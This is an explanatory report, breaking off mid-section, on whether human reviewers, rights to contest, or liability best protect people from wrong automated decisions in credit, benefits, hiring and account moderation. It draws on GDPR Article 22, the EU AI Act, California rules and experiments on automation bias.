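# Can human oversight protect people from wrong automated decisions, or do contestability and liability work better?

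## What is an automated decision, and what can go wrong for the person it concerns?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a human makes largely by following the system's output. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, public agencies to check benefit claims, employers to sort job applications, and online platforms to close accounts. The system need not involve artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, covers fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as well as machine learning in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

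The definition includes decisions that a person signs, because that person may have no influence on the outcome. If an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a habit that researchers call automation bias, the EDPS regards the process as automated in effect, no matter who formally makes the final decision. Lawyers also use a narrower term, "solely automated decision", for a decision whose outcome no person really influences. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts such decisions.

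An automated decision can involve several parties. The developer builds and supplies the system. The deployer, such as a bank, an employer or an agency, uses it to decide about people. The reviewer, often called the human in the loop, checks the system's output in individual cases. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Meta is when it closes Instagram accounts with its own software. Many decisions have no reviewer. The decision subject may not know that a system was involved. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a wire report of November 2026, cites experts who suggest this is one reason so few job applicants have sued over screening software.

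### From data to outcome

Most of these systems convert data about a person into a score or a category, then apply a threshold to the score to determine the outcome.

Credit is the simplest case. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with credit scores. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes its method. SCHUFA estimates the probability that a person will repay by assigning them to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has behaved. A bank compares this probability with the lowest figure it will accept. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

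Someone has to choose the lowest score a bank will accept, and any choice leads to some mistakes. Raising this cut-off makes the bank refuse more people who would have repaid, while lowering it leads to more loans that will not be repaid. When the developer produces the score and the deployer picks the cut-off, either can cause a wrong refusal.

In a benefit claim, the score may simply be the total income on file, and the program refuses everyone above the legal limit. Some agencies instead sort people into classes. According to the EDPS, Poland's employment service used a profiling program between 2014 and 2019 that put each job seeker into one of three categories based on age, education and work history. The category determined how much support the person could get. The service's advisers had formal authority to change the category.

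Job screening often works by ranking. Two applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in January 2026. According to their complaint, as summarised in the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), Eightfold scored candidates from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, and low scorers were often eliminated before anyone had looked at their applications. Eightfold disputes the allegations. Ranking can exclude people even without a formal threshold. If a recruiter has time to read only the top fifty of two thousand ranked applications, the other 1,950 applicants lose the job without anyone deciding to reject them.

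On Facebook and Instagram, the score is a count of strikes against the account. Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes the rules. When Meta removes a post, it may also add a strike to the account. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta disables an account that collects enough of them. Meta can also disable an account for a single serious violation, which it assesses case by case. The account in this decision had more than 70,000 followers and was close to but below the strike threshold. Its owner had posted threats of violence against a journalist, and Meta's staff disabled the account after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

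People can be involved at almost any stage of an automated decision. They can check the data before it goes in, review every output, review only the borderline ones, or hear complaints afterwards. Their role can also change quickly. In March 2026 Meta announced plans to give AI more power over which accounts to close, and some months later it dismissed thousands of employees, some of whom had been doing that work, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report. Meta's software increasingly handles the appeals as well.

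### What can go wrong

Deployers have legitimate reasons to automate decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan cites studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. He also cites high error rates in systems that courts, schools, police forces and welfare agencies have used. Both findings can be true because an algorithm that performs well in a study may have little in common with the product an agency buys.

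*Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-Making and Generative AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sorts the resulting harms into four groups by what the person loses: loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment, and loss of liberty or life. These groups help in judging the stakes, but knowing what went wrong helps more in choosing a protection, because a safeguard that catches a mistyped income figure may do nothing about a biased model.

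The most obvious failure is factual error. The data may be false. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that it drew inaccurate or incomplete information about them from outside sources. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the company's spokesman replied that it relies only on what candidates submit or employers share. The inference may also be false even when all the data is true. A credit score describes how a group behaved, and some members of a group with poor repayment records would have repaid.

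Camille Hanson, who teaches English online, lost Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers in March 2026 when Meta accused her of fraud. Her appeal failed within about a week. After the New York Times raised her case and four others, Meta conceded that it had closed two of the five accounts by mistake, including hers. Five accounts that journalists picked out do not show how common such errors are. Meta says its new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than its human staff, and it attributes all five closures to older tools. Even if the figure is right, a lower error rate gives Hanson no way to show that her accounts were closed by mistake.

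Automated decisions can also discriminate, which may be invisible in any single decision because it lies in the pattern across many. FPF's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) separates unlawful cases from those that are merely unfair. In the United States, a hiring tool that excludes candidates by year of birth is unlawful, while one that filters them by distance from the workplace is typically legal, although it can shut out people of colour. A system trained on past data can have the same effect without any such filter. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the employment lawyer Anthony May describes a system that learns from a firm's successful executives, all of whom went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse, and then looks for similar people.

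The lawsuit in that headline concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use for hiring. The judge has dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but has let the plaintiffs proceed with the claim that its tools disadvantage some groups regardless of intent. Workday denies this, saying that its software considers only qualifications and that the company tests for bias. No court has yet decided who is right. Neither an applicant with a single rejection email nor a reviewer who saw only that applicant's file could settle the question, because the evidence comes from comparing groups.

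Rigid rules can harm people even when the data are correct and the system works as designed. Green explains that officials who deal with the public are supposed to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and that these duties conflict. An algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, even though a claimant may be in hardship that no document records, or may have an income on file that stopped last week. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost six Facebook and Instagram accounts after hackers broke into them. Meta maintained that it had closed the accounts correctly because the hackers had violated its child-safety rules, although Rodney herself had not. Giving officials discretion is not a simple solution, because an official who can bend a rule for one claimant can also apply it harshly to another, and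 Green accepts that no objectively right balance exists.

A decision can also wrong a person through the way it is made. Meta notified Rodney that its technology had detected a violation and had taken action as a result. It accused her of sharing material that exploited children. She sent identity documents, complained to federal and state agencies and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and judged algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones. These findings are about perception and do not prove that an accurate automated refusal harms anyone. Many people would presumably prefer a quick, correct answer to a slow, courteous one. But on most accounts of fair treatment, it is a harm to face a serious accusation with nobody to hear the reply, and it would have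 been a harm to Rodney even if the accusation had been true.

Finally, there may be nobody who has to answer for the decision. OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, had failed to get a loan and wanted to know why. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that the lenders made the decisions. The lender could not have helped her, because lenders generally do not know the factors and weights. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by treating the score as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

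There is a similar dispute over hiring. Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff against Workday, says that employers using its tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday answers that its customers configure the tools and make their own decisions. That may be accurate, but it means Mobley would have to pursue a hundred employers separately, none of which built the software. The judge will hear arguments in March 2027 on whether applicants may sue as a class.

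### An invented example: 100,000 benefit claims

Wrong outcomes are the easiest failures to count, and an invented example helps compare what different protections could do about them. Suppose an agency's system decides 100,000 benefit claims in a year. It refuses 20,000, and 4,000 of those refusals are wrong. It approves 80,000, and 1,000 of those approvals are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
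|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Approved | 79,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| All claims | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The agency could truthfully advertise a system that is right 95 percent of the time. But for a claimant who is refused, the chance that the decision is wrong is one in five, compared with one in eighty for a claimant who is approved. Of the 83,000 people entitled to the benefit, the system approved 79,000 and refused 4,000, so roughly one in 21 goes without it.

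The table is based on the assumption that each claim has a right answer under the agency's rules, and that someone with all the facts could find it. In practice nobody has a list of the 5,000 wrong decisions. If the agency had one, it wouldn't need safeguards. The table also doesn't show who the 4,000 are. They might be spread evenly among the claimants or nearly all belong to one ethnic group, and the accuracy figure would be 95 percent either way.

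### Before the decision, after it, and after the harm

Three protections can apply to those 5,000 decisions, each at a different stage. The first is human oversight, in which a reviewer checks individual outputs before or as they take effect, so a wrong refusal may never reach the claimant. The EDPS considers this the most consequential stage for a person to step in, because harm can still be avoided. The claimant doesn't have to do anything, and in principle oversight covers wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. But the reviewer has to find 5,000 errors among 100,000 claims without knowing where they are.

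Human oversight in this sense differs from institutional oversight, which is scrutiny of whether and how an agency may use a system. Green wants governments to rely on institutional oversight. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human checks it proposes work, and obtain approval after public review.

Contestability is the decision subject's real ability to challenge a decision after it has gone out and have it changed. An appeal button, which Hanson had, is not enough by itself. In the example, contestation starts from a much smaller set of cases, the 20,000 refusals. The people refused know things about their own lives that the file may lack, but they have to notice the mistake and have the energy to fight it. Contestation also corrects almost none of the 1,000 wrong approvals, since few people appeal against money they have received.

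Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, comes last. It is strict if the injured person does not have to prove fault, and fault-based otherwise. By the time it applies, the claimant may have fallen behind with the rent or lost the flat, and compensation for a lost home is not the same as keeping it. But liability also acts beforehand, because an agency that expects to compensate every wrongly refused claimant has a reason to test its system, correct its data and perhaps hire competent reviewers before it sends the first letter. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the payments and how many people will claim them. If one in a hundred of the 4,000 wrongly refused claimants sues and wins, the agency pays compensation for 40 refusals and nothing for the other 3,960.

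## What does the law ask of the human in the loop?

Lawmakers want a person to take part in automated decisions for several reasons. One is accuracy, since a reviewer may notice the program's mistakes. Another is dignity, the idea that it degrades people to have a machine sort them without any human considering their case. Lawmakers also hope for individual justice, meaning a decision that fits the particular claimant's circumstances. And they want someone answerable, because an official, unlike a program, can explain a decision to a court or lose a job over it.

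These reasons call for different reviewers. A reviewer meant to improve accuracy must be right more often than the system when the two disagree. Dignity might require only that somebody competent reads the file with an open mind, even if the outcome rarely changes. A reviewer who is held accountable needs real power over the result, or the wrong person will be blamed. A statute that requires only "a human" doesn't specify which of these reviewers it means. Green found that policymakers invoke human rights and dignity when they call for oversight but rarely cite evidence that oversight serves those values. The policies that do cite research usually express reservations, particularly about people relying too much on the machine.

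Some legal scholars think a right to a human decision is the wrong tool. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that such a right has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He still wants the law to involve humans before, after and above the loop, and to give people other ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had raised similar doubts in 2020. He argued against a general right to a human decision and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality. On this view, if a program makes fewer and fairer mistakes than the officials it replaces, a claimant who insists on an official is less likely to get a correct answer.

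In the same year, Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defended human judgment with an argument that does not depend on how well calibrated a system is. He argued that individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, not by generalising from other cases. A statistical system cannot do this because it works by generalising. Even a more accurate version of SCHUFA's credit score would describe a group rather than the individual applicant.

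Huq and Binns disagree about whether society owes people an individual assessment even when it produces more mistakes. Binns has the better case where the rules call for judgment, such as whether a family is in hardship, and a much weaker one where the only issue is whether an income exceeds a limit. His argument also depends on the reviewer judging the individual, which the program cannot do, but a bank clerk who refuses a loan because people from the applicant's street tend not to repay is generalising as crudely as any algorithm. As for Adams-Prassl's verdict, error rates can show that human checks fail as quality control, but they cannot settle whether anyone should face a life-changing refusal that no person has considered.

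### Three approaches in 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches in them.

Twenty of the documents, all of them passed or proposed legislation, restrict "solely" automated decisions. The GDPR is the model for many of them. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default. Brazil, Bahrain, Québec and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people concerned, most commonly review on request.

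Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive for federal agencies is among the firmest because it requires a human to make the final decision wherever the likely impact is high or very high. But ten of the fourteen concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare, where discretion is mainly used to defend the tool. For example, the COMPAS program estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court accepted that COMPAS was imperfect but still allowed judges to consult it in sentencing because they could decide how much weight to give it. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similarly told critics of a program that scores reports of child neglect that supervisors had full discretion over which reports to investigate. Judges and supervisors in these systems may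 depart from the score, but nobody has to check whether they ever do.

The remaining seven documents, two passed or proposed laws and five pieces of guidance, require "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three components from them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to overrule the system, understand how it reaches its outputs, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Washington State, for instance, requires "meaningful human review" when its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions.

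The legislation Green found mostly relies on the least demanding of the three approaches. This result is more useful than the counts, which do not measure how common each approach is worldwide. Green deliberately included papers on two controversial kinds of risk assessment, which account for most of the discretion group, and his survey dates from 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

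Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such restrictions are older than the GDPR, and Future of Privacy Forum (2022) traces them in data protection laws back to the 1970s.

The article therefore applies only if there is a decision about a person, the decision is solely automated, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. In the reading that the law firm Covington (2025) reports, "solely automated" means that no human is meaningfully involved. The loss of a benefit is a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. The article names profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone, as one form of automated processing. A program that issues speeding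 fines from camera images makes automated decisions without profiling, but it would be profiling drivers if the size of the fine also depended on their habits over several months.

Under the three exceptions in Article 22(2), a deployer may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the invented example of 100,000 benefit claims, the agency would need no reviewer if parliament had passed a law authorising the system with such safeguards. Where a deployer relies on contract or consent, the person still has the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

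Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right that each person has to invoke. If it were only a right, a deployer could automate freely until somebody objected. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, treats Article 22 as a ban, and the CJEU took the same view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21).

That judgment is best known for its ruling on which step in a chain counts as the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself a decision whenever a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 because it refused nobody, and the bank could say that its own staff had decided. In such cases, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions for its scoring. The court seriously doubted that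 the German statute on credit scoring could supply one, but left the German court to decide.

As a result, having a bank clerk sign whatever the score suggests no longer takes the whole process outside Article 22. But the court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply. A lender that refuses six in ten low scorers, after also looking at their bank statements, is a harder case than a bank that almost always follows the score. The developer of the score may not know which kind of lender it is supplying.

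### The nominal reviewer

The word "solely" lets deployers avoid the rule at little cost. Suppose the benefits agency hires a clerk to confirm its 20,000 refusals, spending two minutes on each, which takes about 670 hours, or seventeen weeks for one employee. Read literally, Article 22 no longer applies to any of those refusals, because a person took part in every one. The claimants then lose its protections, even though the clerk may not have corrected any of the 4,000 wrong refusals.

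Green argues that laws on solely automated decisions can encourage superficial oversight, because having a human rubber-stamp decisions is easier than meeting the legal requirements. He adds that these laws miss many of the most disputed systems. In criminal courts and child welfare, a human usually makes the final decision already, so these laws don't apply.

Regulators have tried to close this gap by interpreting the law. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator has said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023, when it treated several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions. These included the deactivation of drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, although Uber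 said its staff had been involved.

A decision subject who suspects that the reviewer merely rubber-stamped the decision will still find this hard to prove. The refusal letter carries a name either way, and the deployer holds the evidence that could expose a nominal reviewer, such as the time spent on each file and the number of outputs changed. A high rate of agreement with the system is not suspicious by itself, since even a perfect reviewer in the invented example would confirm 95 percent of the decisions.

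Even careful reviewers can leave people unprotected, depending on which files they see. According to research on the scope of Article 22 described in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, human input into a process may never reach some of the people in it. An agency might send its 10,000 borderline claims to officials and let the program decide the other 90,000. The process would include plenty of meaningful human involvement, but no official would see a claim that the program classed as a clear refusal because of a mistyped income. The same problem arises when a recruiter reads only the top fifty of two thousand ranked applications. Article 22 protects the other 1,950 applicants only if a court treats the ranking, and not the recruiter's final choice, as the decision about them.

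### The fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the largest GDPR penalty so far for automated decisions. Only Meta has received a bigger GDPR fine, for sending European users' data to the United States, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with a complaint in France, but the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

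The case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The authority also found that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. It concluded that Uber had acted without warning or human involvement and had not adequately informed the drivers. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had suddenly lost their whole income.

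Uber denies much of this and says it will appeal. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and leaves out everyone whom the fraud checks suspended, so it doesn't show how many people the case concerns. The authority says it calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025.

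The appeal may reduce or overturn the fine, as has often happened with European penalties against large technology companies. If the fine stands, it will give deployers a strong financial reason to involve real people in such decisions. The drivers will receive none of the money, because a regulator's fine goes to the state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers find out how Uber's algorithms treated them, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

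### Will the EU change Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have recast Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. It would also have relaxed the contract exception, so that a deployer could call automation necessary even where a human could have made the same decision. Businesses would have gained certainty, but a bank would no longer have had to explain why it needed a program to make decisions its staff could make.

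The governments of the member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, soon moved away from this plan. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the Council's first compromise text. The Council agreed its formal position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, and *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, from the Society for Computers & Law, both list the GDPR amendments the Council wants, and neither includes one to Article 22. The Council has very probably left the article as it is, though a summary can omit a small change.

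The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. In June 2026, two of its committees published a joint draft report. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to the privacy organisation noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, and the present Article 22 applies in full until they produce a new law.

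### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. A deployer can avoid the restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a person, but adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. Annex III lists the high-risk areas, which include recruitment, creditworthiness and access to essential services such as public benefits.

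Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

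Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. In some cases, the people affected can also demand an explanation under Article 86.

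Together, the two articles describe a much better reviewer than the clerk with two minutes per file, but they regulate the conditions for oversight, not its results. Neither sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per case. They also don't generally require anyone to look at each refusal, so a deployer might argue that it is enough for trained staff to watch the system's overall performance. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, but it requires no equivalent check before a job applicant is rejected.

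The AI Act's oversight rules also don't cover every automated decision. The Act normally excludes programs that only apply rules written by people, such as an income limit for a benefit. Meta's account closures are automated decisions too, but Annex III does not list the moderation of social media accounts. Popescu Ljungholm (2026) argues in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* that Article 22 and the AI Act both leave structural gaps in the protection of fundamental rights.

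These duties do not yet bind anyone in the Annex III areas. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus that moved much faster than the changes to the GDPR. Parliament approved the text in June 2026, and it was adopted on 29 June. *The Digital Omnibus*, a review by the law firm NautaDutilh, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The adopted text kept the Act's basic design but weakened a general duty to train staff. Developers and deployers must now help their employees learn about AI, but they need not guarantee a particular level of competence. The specific requirement in Article 26 for competent overseers remains, but it will apply sixteen months later than planned.

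### California's two texts

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more exactly than the GDPR does. Its rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027 to businesses that use personal data to decide about loans, housing, education, employment or health care. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can show that its technology does neither by having a human reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

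A clerk who confirms refusals without opening the file fails this test, regardless of job title. Deployers under it also know in advance what they must arrange, whereas European deployers have to work out what a regulator will consider "meaningful". But the test concerns procedure, so a reviewer who reads everything and has full authority passes it even if they agree with every one of the system's mistakes. The business then doesn't have to give the person affected the notices and choices that the rules on automated decisions would otherwise require.

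One of those choices is to opt out of the automated process. A business may withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, considers what the person submits and can overturn the decision. This exception lets a business replace a safeguard before the decision with one after it. A lender that refuses 20,000 applicants would then need reviewers only for those who appeal, perhaps a few hundred. The reviewers would have more time for each case and would hear the applicant's side. But an applicant who did not realise that the refusal was a mistake would get no review.

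Senate Bill 947, which concerns automated systems at work, asks more of the reviewer than the privacy rules do. It requires an employer to corroborate the system's output with another source before acting on it, whereas the privacy rules let a manager look at all the relevant information and still base the decision on the score alone. If a program flagged a warehouse worker as too slow, for example, the manager might have to check the shift records and find out whether the worker's scanner had been broken. This is closer to the individual assessment that Binns defends, and it leaves a record that an outsider can inspect. But the bill's enforcement provisions are limited, and an employer who expects no consequences has little reason to do the checking.

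## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Every law that requires a human reviewer relies on that person to notice when the system is wrong. Green reviewed the research in 2022 and concluded from the vast majority of it that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. Most of the evidence since then also counts against human oversight, but reviewers fail in different ways, and a few groups have done well.

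Human review can increase the number of wrong decisions. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In the invented benefits agency, 5,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong before review. Reviewers who caught half of those would correct 2,500. If they also wrongly changed 3 percent of the 95,000 correct decisions, they would add 2,850 mistakes, and the agency would end the year with 5,350 wrong decisions instead of 5,000.

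Researchers can rarely measure these rates directly in a working agency, so they infer them from what later happened to people or run experiments where they know the right answer.

### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, gives the usual definitions. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the system did not flag, and an error of commission by following wrong advice from the system. For example, a clerk makes an error of omission by not opening an approved claim because the program raised no warning, when the claimant earns too much. A clerk who opens a refused claim, sees a payslip that contradicts the file and still confirms the refusal makes an error of commission.

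Researchers found both errors in aviation and in monitoring work long before they studied them in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people overlook signs of a mistake or assume the machine knows better, and a general preference for mental shortcuts makes both more likely. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort matters in office work, where a reviewer can often agree with a click but has to write a justification to disagree.

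Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by working fast, to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no automation bias, experts did tasks from their own field. Thirteen studies is a small sample, though, and experts can also be misled. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

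### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of hiring and lending decisions in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so they recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for doing a job. Each also got a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units. The applicant could pay back any part of it or none, which stood in for repaying a bank.

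The team used these results to train two kinds of prediction program. The fair program used an applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory program, which the researchers call "generic", also used gender and nationality. It gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

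Each of the 1,411 professionals then chose between two applicants twelve times. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair program's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory program's. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid each participant according to how well one of the applicants that participant chose had performed.

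Participants followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one and, despite the warning, rated the two equally fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Participants barely followed either program. Even when the program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A shorter conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it too readily.

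The professionals did no better with a program than without one. Those who decided alone did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random.

| Average result per chosen applicant | No program | Fair program | Discriminatory program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid, actual choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: units repaid, had they followed the program | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
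| Hiring: correct sums, actual choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums, had they followed the program | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The discriminatory program's influence was weak, but it changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who saw its grades chose fewer Italians. The two publications describe the effect on gender differently. Without a program, participants on average favoured women. According to the conference paper, the discriminatory program turned this into discrimination against women. According to the detailed analysis in the longer report, it mainly cancelled out the preference for women and produced a bias against them only among male participants. In both accounts, the program shifted choices towards men and the professionals did not stop it.

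Participants also brought their own biases. Before the choices began, the researchers asked them what kind of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences predicted whom people chose about as strongly with either program as with none. The fair program ignored nationality, yet German participants who used it were still biased against Italian applicants. Reassuringly, the researchers found no sign that prejudiced users used the fair program to discriminate more precisely, a risk they had considered.

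In later interviews, thirteen participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the profession, but most reviewers work for the organization that uses the system, and that very likely affects how often they object.

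The experiment is a limited test of oversight. Nobody asked the participants to look for discrimination. They were choosing applicants for a few euros, with no law to obey and no rejected person who might complain. The payments also rewarded them for following the discriminatory program, because gender and nationality made its predictions more accurate. The researchers did not check the programs on a separate group of applicants, so the gains in the table may be inflated. Still, the experiment does show that telling professionals a program discriminates is not enough to make them discount its advice.

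### Is a person with a machine better than the machine alone?

The professionals in the experiment would have earned more by always following the program's recommendations, and this is a common result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation made better predictions than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

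Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 such experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This loss was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was more accurate.

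Agencies and banks usually buy a system because they believe it is more accurate than their staff. If they are right, a reviewer is likely to lower its accuracy, which is awkward for lawmakers who require human review.

The comparison is a demanding test. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish error detection, in which a person finds and corrects faulty outputs, from synergy, in which the person and the system together outperform either alone. Reviewers can detect errors without achieving synergy. But if the combination is less accurate than the machine alone, the reviewers must have added more mistakes than they removed. The average also gives little information about which mistakes they added or removed. An agency might accept six additional wrong approvals to prevent five wrong refusals, but that would count as a failure if judged by the total number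 of errors.

The pooled experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they did not test more recent systems. In many of them, people made the decision themselves with advice on the screen, rather than checking a decision a system had already made.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

American courts offer some of the best evidence from real decisions, because judges can ignore the risk scores they receive, and court records later show what released defendants did.

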